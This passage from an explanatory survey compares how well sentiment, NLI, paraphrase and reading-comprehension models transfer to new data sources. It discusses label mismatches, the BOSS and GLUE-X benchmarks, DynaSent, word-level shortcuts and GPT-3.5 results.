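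A model trained on one kind of "neutral" does badly on the other. Potts and colleagues took a RoBERTa classifier trained on reviews and trained it further on their own labels, in which "neutral" means a sentence has no sentiment. Its F1 on their neutral sentences rose steadily, while its F1 on the neutral class of the older datasets fell steeply. Since "positive" and "negative" are the stable labels, researchers usually drop everything in between to keep a sentiment comparison clean. This makes the task easier, because the model never has to decide whether a text expresses an opinion.

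Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether SST-2 classifiers were less confident about text from elsewhere, such as newsgroup posts and photo captions, than about film reviews. When one text of each kind was picked at random, the bag-of-words model was less confident about the non-review text only 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. For BERT, the figure was 88%.

NLI datasets disagree about labels in a way that is harder to avoid. GLUE-X averages the score of an MNLI-trained model over the mismatched half of MNLI, SNLI and SICK, the dataset whose definition of contradiction seems narrower than SNLI's. T5-large averaged 76.4%. Yuan and colleagues trained the same type of model on MNLI and measured 87.3% on SNLI, and its score on the mismatched half is probably close to its 88.8% on the matched half. If the three datasets count equally, that leaves

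3 × 76.4 − 87.3 − 88.8 = 53.1

for SICK. Without SICK, the average would be about 88%, less than a point below the score on the training source. Much of the apparent weakness of NLI models in GLUE-X therefore seems to come from one dataset with different labels. The calculation combines two separately trained models, so it is only approximate, but 53% is close to what BERT scored when moving from MNLI to SICK in the experiments described earlier.

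Paraphrase labels depend on how much two sentences may differ in detail and still count as equivalent. Two questions can have the same answer without being equivalent, and two news sentences can report the same event with different details. Models do badly when moved from one paraphrase dataset to another. ELECTRA-large fell from 92.6% on MRPC, a set of news sentence pairs, to 70.0% on QQP and Twitter pairs. Differences in labelling could explain some of the drop, as could the change of text.

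### Which shifts are available

Reviews come with the product name, restaurant type and website, so researchers can divide them in many ways without collecting new labels. NLI and paraphrase pairs usually have to be created. This difference affects which tests researchers use. For example, *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) tests sentiment analysis on tweets, product reviews, Yelp reviews and financial news, and NLI on SNLI and the challenge set HANS. Only HANS was designed to defeat a shortcut, so average losses on these sets would not be a fair comparison of the two tasks.

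Hendrycks and colleagues used only natural shifts. The table shows each model's score on the source it was trained on, then on another source. The Yelp row averages all 12 combinations of training on reviews of one type of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and testing on another. Similarity is a graded version of the paraphrase task, scored by correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100).

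| Task and shift | Bag of words | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: SST-2 to IMDb | 80.6 / 73.9 | 91.9 / 87.5 | 95.6 / 92.8 |
| Sentiment: IMDb to SST-2 | 85.9 / 78.3 | 91.8 / 87.6 | 94.3 / 91.0 |
| Sentiment: between cuisines on Yelp | 85.4 / 82.9 | 91.3 / 90.4 | 93.1 / 92.2 |
| NLI: MNLI telephone calls to letters | – | 81.4 / 82.3 | 89.6 / 90.0 |
| NLI: MNLI telephone calls to face-to-face talk | – | 81.4 / 80.8 | 89.6 / 89.4 |
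| Similarity: photo captions to video captions | 39.7 / 4.4 | 91.8 / 89.5 | 94.2 / 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines to news sentences | 26.8 / 10.1 | 87.0 / 69.9 | 91.3 / 75.5 |
| Reading comprehension: CNN to Daily Mail | – | 53.2 / 46.7 | 71.5 / 72.2 |
| Reading comprehension: Daily Mail to CNN | – | 48.2 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 73.0 |

BERT's performance was less stable on sentiment analysis than on natural language inference. It lost over 4 points between the film review datasets SST-2 and IMDb, but almost nothing between genres of MNLI, probably because MNLI's genres share one annotation procedure while SST-2 and IMDb differ in their writers and text length. On reading comprehension, BERT trained on CNN scored 6.5 points lower on Daily Mail than on CNN (the source drop), mostly because the Daily Mail questions are harder. A BERT model trained on Daily Mail scored only 48.2% on that dataset, 1.5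 points more than the CNN-trained model (the target drop).

The bag-of-words results support a firmer conclusion, that knowing which words occur helps a model classify sentiment in new data but is nearly useless for judging how two sentences relate. Moving between cuisines lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.5 points on average, to 82.9%. On similarity, it was weak to begin with and lost most of its correlation on the new source. The simple way the model compares two sentences explains only part of that failure.

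Some sentiment shifts are more severe. Hendrycks and colleagues also had BERT predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, from one to five. Its performance held up when the reviews changed from men's to women's clothing, but dropped when they changed from baby clothing to music.

### Whether SST and IMDb are too alike

Yuan and colleagues object that many sentiment studies test models on data that barely differ from the training data. Their main example is the pairing of SST with IMDb, which both consist of film reviews and had a similarity of 84.6 on a scale where 100 means identical. They calculated this by using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaging the lists over each dataset, and taking the cosine between the two averages.

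They built a benchmark suite called BOSS to correct this, choosing the datasets for each task by three rules:

1. The training dataset should be large and varied. For sentiment, they chose Amazon reviews covering 29 types of product.
2. The test datasets should come from different sources, with at most one from each source, and should have a low similarity to the training data.
3. Among the remaining candidates, those on which a trained model's score drops most have priority.

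The remaining sentiment test sets are DynaSent, SST, and tweets from the SemEval shared task. The NLI model is trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, WANLI, and the contract dataset ContractNLI. The reading comprehension model is trained on SQuAD and tested on AdversarialQA, NewsQA, and SearchQA.

The figures that guided the choice of sentiment datasets also reveal a weakness in the similarity measure.

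| Test dataset | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of T5-large trained on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews, two labels) | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb (two labels) | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | 24.7 | 49.9% |

DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews than Yelp is, yet T5-large scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp. IMDb and SST are about equally distant from Amazon, but the scores on them differ by over 17 points, probably because this version of SST includes neutral sentences and IMDb has none. The similarity measure seems to capture mainly what the texts are about, and not how hard or long the sentences are or what the labels mean.

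SST and IMDb both cover only films, so the objection to the pair is correct about topic, but it is overstated. An average IMDb review has about 230 words and an average SST sentence about 19, and Hendrycks and colleagues measured larger losses between the two datasets than between reviews of different cuisines. The pair can test whether a classifier copes with a change of length and register, but not whether it works on anything other than films.

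BOSS is well suited to comparing models on one task, but its scores can't establish whether sentiment analysis transfers better or worse than NLI. Its third rule favours datasets on which models do badly, so a large average loss is partly a result of the selection. For NLI, BOSS leaves out two datasets on which the MNLI-trained model scored above 75%. It keeps WANLI despite a similarity to MNLI of 85.2, which is higher than the figure that counted against SST and IMDb. The stated reason is that WANLI was built from MNLI, so some similarity is to be expected.

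### How much room for error is left

Yang and colleagues did not choose their test data to produce large drops in performance. They trained encoders and other models of up to 774 million parameters on the GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For SST-2, these were reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, is the GLUE task closest to reading comprehension. People labelled 1,000 examples from each new source after receiving instructions and a few examples from the original source.

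| | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 97.3 / 94.7 | 89.3 / 76.9 | 89.8 / 77.2 | 93.7 / 80.4 |
| BERT-base | 92.9 / 89.4 | 83.6 / 70.9 | 89.4 / 67.5 | 91.1 / 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 90.9 / 82.5 | 82.6 / 69.7 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 88.8 / 76.4 |
| People, other sources only | 92.4 | 84.1 | 78.5 or 85.4 | 81.1 |

Seven of the 19 models scored higher than people on the new sentiment reviews, but none did on NLI. The comparison with people is uncertain for paraphrase, because the paper gives two human scores for QQP and describes its human figures for the paraphrase tasks as provisional.

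Once a model outscores people on reviews from other websites, there is little room to measure further improvement. Some of the remaining errors must also come from the labels. For example, someone may give a restaurant four stars but write only about the slow service, so a careful reader's answer won't match the label. A model might predict such labels better than a person because it has learned what four-star reviewers tend to complain about. Above roughly 92% accuracy, further gains may therefore reflect knowledge of rating habits more than a better understanding of the text.

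DynaSent is the main argument that the task is not solved. Potts and colleagues collected its 121,634 sentences in two rounds:

1. They trained RoBERTa on five existing review datasets and used it to search Yelp reviews for difficult sentences. Half of the sample consisted of sentences that the model called positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Five crowdworkers then labelled each sentence.
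2. They trained a new RoBERTa model with the added sentences and asked workers to fool it, mostly by editing a sentence from a review. Five others labelled each result. Workers succeeded in about 19% of cases.

One of the sentences reads "This concept is really cool in name only." The model labelled it "positive", but most annotators chose "negative". In another, the writer scheduled some work for three weeks later. The model classified this as a complaint, while four of five annotators said it expressed no opinion.

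The researchers picked the test sentences so that the model used in each round would score exactly at chance, an F1 of 33.3%. They estimate human F1 at 88% for the first round and 90% for the second. Because the chance-level scores result from this selection, they don't measure how often such sentences occur. The first model's F1 on the second round is a fairer measure, because the researchers selected those sentences to fool the second model. It was 56.8%, compared with 72% to 80% on ordinary three-label reviews.

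Training on such sentences also helped the second model, which reached 81.4% on the first round, although F1 on Yelp reviews fell from 79.7% to 73.1%. Potts and colleagues attribute this drop to the stricter neutral label, but they had also cut the number of Yelp reviews in the training data from 650,000 to 90,000.

DynaSent shows that strong classifiers from 2020 misread many sentences that people find clear. A company sorting reviews might encounter few such sentences. A review also usually has several sentences, so a classifier that misreads one can still get the overall opinion from the rest.

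### Good transfer with word-level cues

The argument for using sentiment analysis to test generalisation is that the labels keep their meaning when the domain changes. If a two-label classifier is moved from reviews of one cuisine to reviews of another, a lower score is therefore easier to interpret than a lower score on SICK. The argument against it is that individual words also remain useful for predicting the labels, so a classifier that relies on them can still score well.

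The reweighting method described earlier shows how a model can rely heavily on single words and still lose little accuracy on a new website. Suppose a model is right on 98% of the reviews in which single words point to the right label and on 60% of those in which they mislead. If they mislead in 15% of reviews on the original website and 20% on the new one, the model's accuracy falls by only 0.05 × (98 − 60), or 1.9 percentage points.

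Researchers can greatly change the reliability of the overlap cue in NLI. The rule "full overlap means entailment" is right for 89% of the pairs it covers in MNLI and 50% of those in HANS. With the same gap of 38 points, the loss would be 0.39 × 38, or about 15 points. The bag-of-words model's 2.5-point loss suggests that natural sentiment shifts change the reliability of opinion words much less. Edited reviews, negation tests and DynaSent are useful because they deliberately raise the share of misleading words.

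Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can transfer well while relying little on the words that people think justify the label. Annotators marked these words in IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The researchers then removed short phrases from the reviews, measured how much each removal changed the model's score for the correct label, and compared the most influential words with the marked ones. RoBERTa-large was among the models that beat people on reviews from other sources, but its agreement with the annotators was the lowest of all, with an F1 of 11.5%. The highest was 20.5%, for ELECTRA-small.

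On SNLI, the models' agreement with people was between 31% and 35%. Short texts make chance agreement more likely, so this does not show that NLI models reason more sensibly. Long reviews also repeat an opinion in several places, so removing one phrase may change little even if the model used it. The low figure for RoBERTa-large could mean that it relies on words people would ignore, or that its prediction depends on words throughout the review.

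Larger models and more pre-training seem to improve generalisation more consistently in sentiment analysis than in NLI or reading comprehension. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared models with equal scores on the training source to test whether those that needed fewer examples to reach that score did better on other sources. Larger BERT models needed fewer examples on all three tasks, but their average scores on other sources improved only for sentiment. Pre-training on more text improved scores on other sources for sentiment and NLI, but made no difference on average for reading comprehension.

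These results depend on the choice of datasets as well as on the task. All the sentiment data came from film and television reviews, while the NLI tests included medical records and HANS. Yuan and colleagues' criticism of using similar datasets applies fairly strongly here. There was an exception even within film reviews, where larger models trained on SST-2 did worse on IMDb than their SST-2 scores predicted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the change from single sentences to whole reviews, which larger models do not seem to handle better. One way to test this would be to split the IMDb reviews into sentences.

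In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, the amount of training and the number of examples, and compared scores on the training source with scores on other sources. For sentiment analysis, the two rose together in a roughly straight line. For reading comprehension, scores on other sources rose slowly at first and then faster. For NLI, they often fell before they rose, which the researchers attribute to models learning word overlap first and the actual task later.

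That explanation is plausible for NLI in general but hard to confirm from their clearest example, the move from MNLI to ANLI. The ANLI scores are all between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. ANLI's test items are also ones that earlier models got wrong, so a model that becomes more like those models will score lower, whether or not it uses a shortcut. The steady line for sentiment does not prove understanding either, since a classifier that keeps learning better weights for opinion words would produce the same pattern.

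### Large language models

LLMs did far better than fine-tuned models on BOSS's sentiment tests, but only slightly better on the other tasks. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few solved examples from the training source and compared it with T5-large fine-tuned on all the training data.

| Task | T5-large: training source | T5-large: mean of other sources | GPT-3.5: training source | GPT-3.5: mean of other sources |
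|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9% | 57.5% | 87.8% | 72.5% |
| NLI | 89.4% | 45.5% | 68.1% | 49.5% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 93.1% | 50.8% | 82.8% | 55.1% |

On DynaSent alone, GPT-3.5 scored 77.2% and T5-large 47.4%. T5-large was trained on thousands of three-star Amazon reviews labelled "neutral", while GPT-3.5 was given only a few examples. DynaSent defines "neutral" differently, which may account for part of the gap. Scores for each label would help show how much. Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own tests of GPT-3.5. Its accuracy was 95.8% on SST-2 and 95.9% on reviews from other sources, but fell from 72.3% to 66.0% on NLI.

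GPT-3.5 dates from the early 2020s, and newer models are much stronger on NLI. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) states that LLMs remain well below people on inference that depends on knowledge from many specialised fields. Part of its evidence concerns BERT and RoBERTa. The LLMs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 all scored above 90% on undamaged new pairs without the known cues, but those pairs were not especially technical, so the claim about specialised fields may still hold. In reading comprehension, it is now often hard to establish that a model used the passage at all.

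Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend publishing robustness results for NLI together with a hypothesis-only analysis and, where possible, results on items written after the model's training. For sentiment, the equivalent of the hypothesis-only analysis would be a bag-of-words score on the same data. Yuan and colleagues point out that a shift in time is the only shift researchers can be sure of with an LLM. Newer test items would be far easier to get for sentiment, because new reviews appear every day with a rating attached, whereas somebody has to write and label every new NLI pair. Such reviews would rule out memorised answers, but most would still express praise and complaints in familiar words, so the test would also need sentences in which those words suggest the wrong sentiment.
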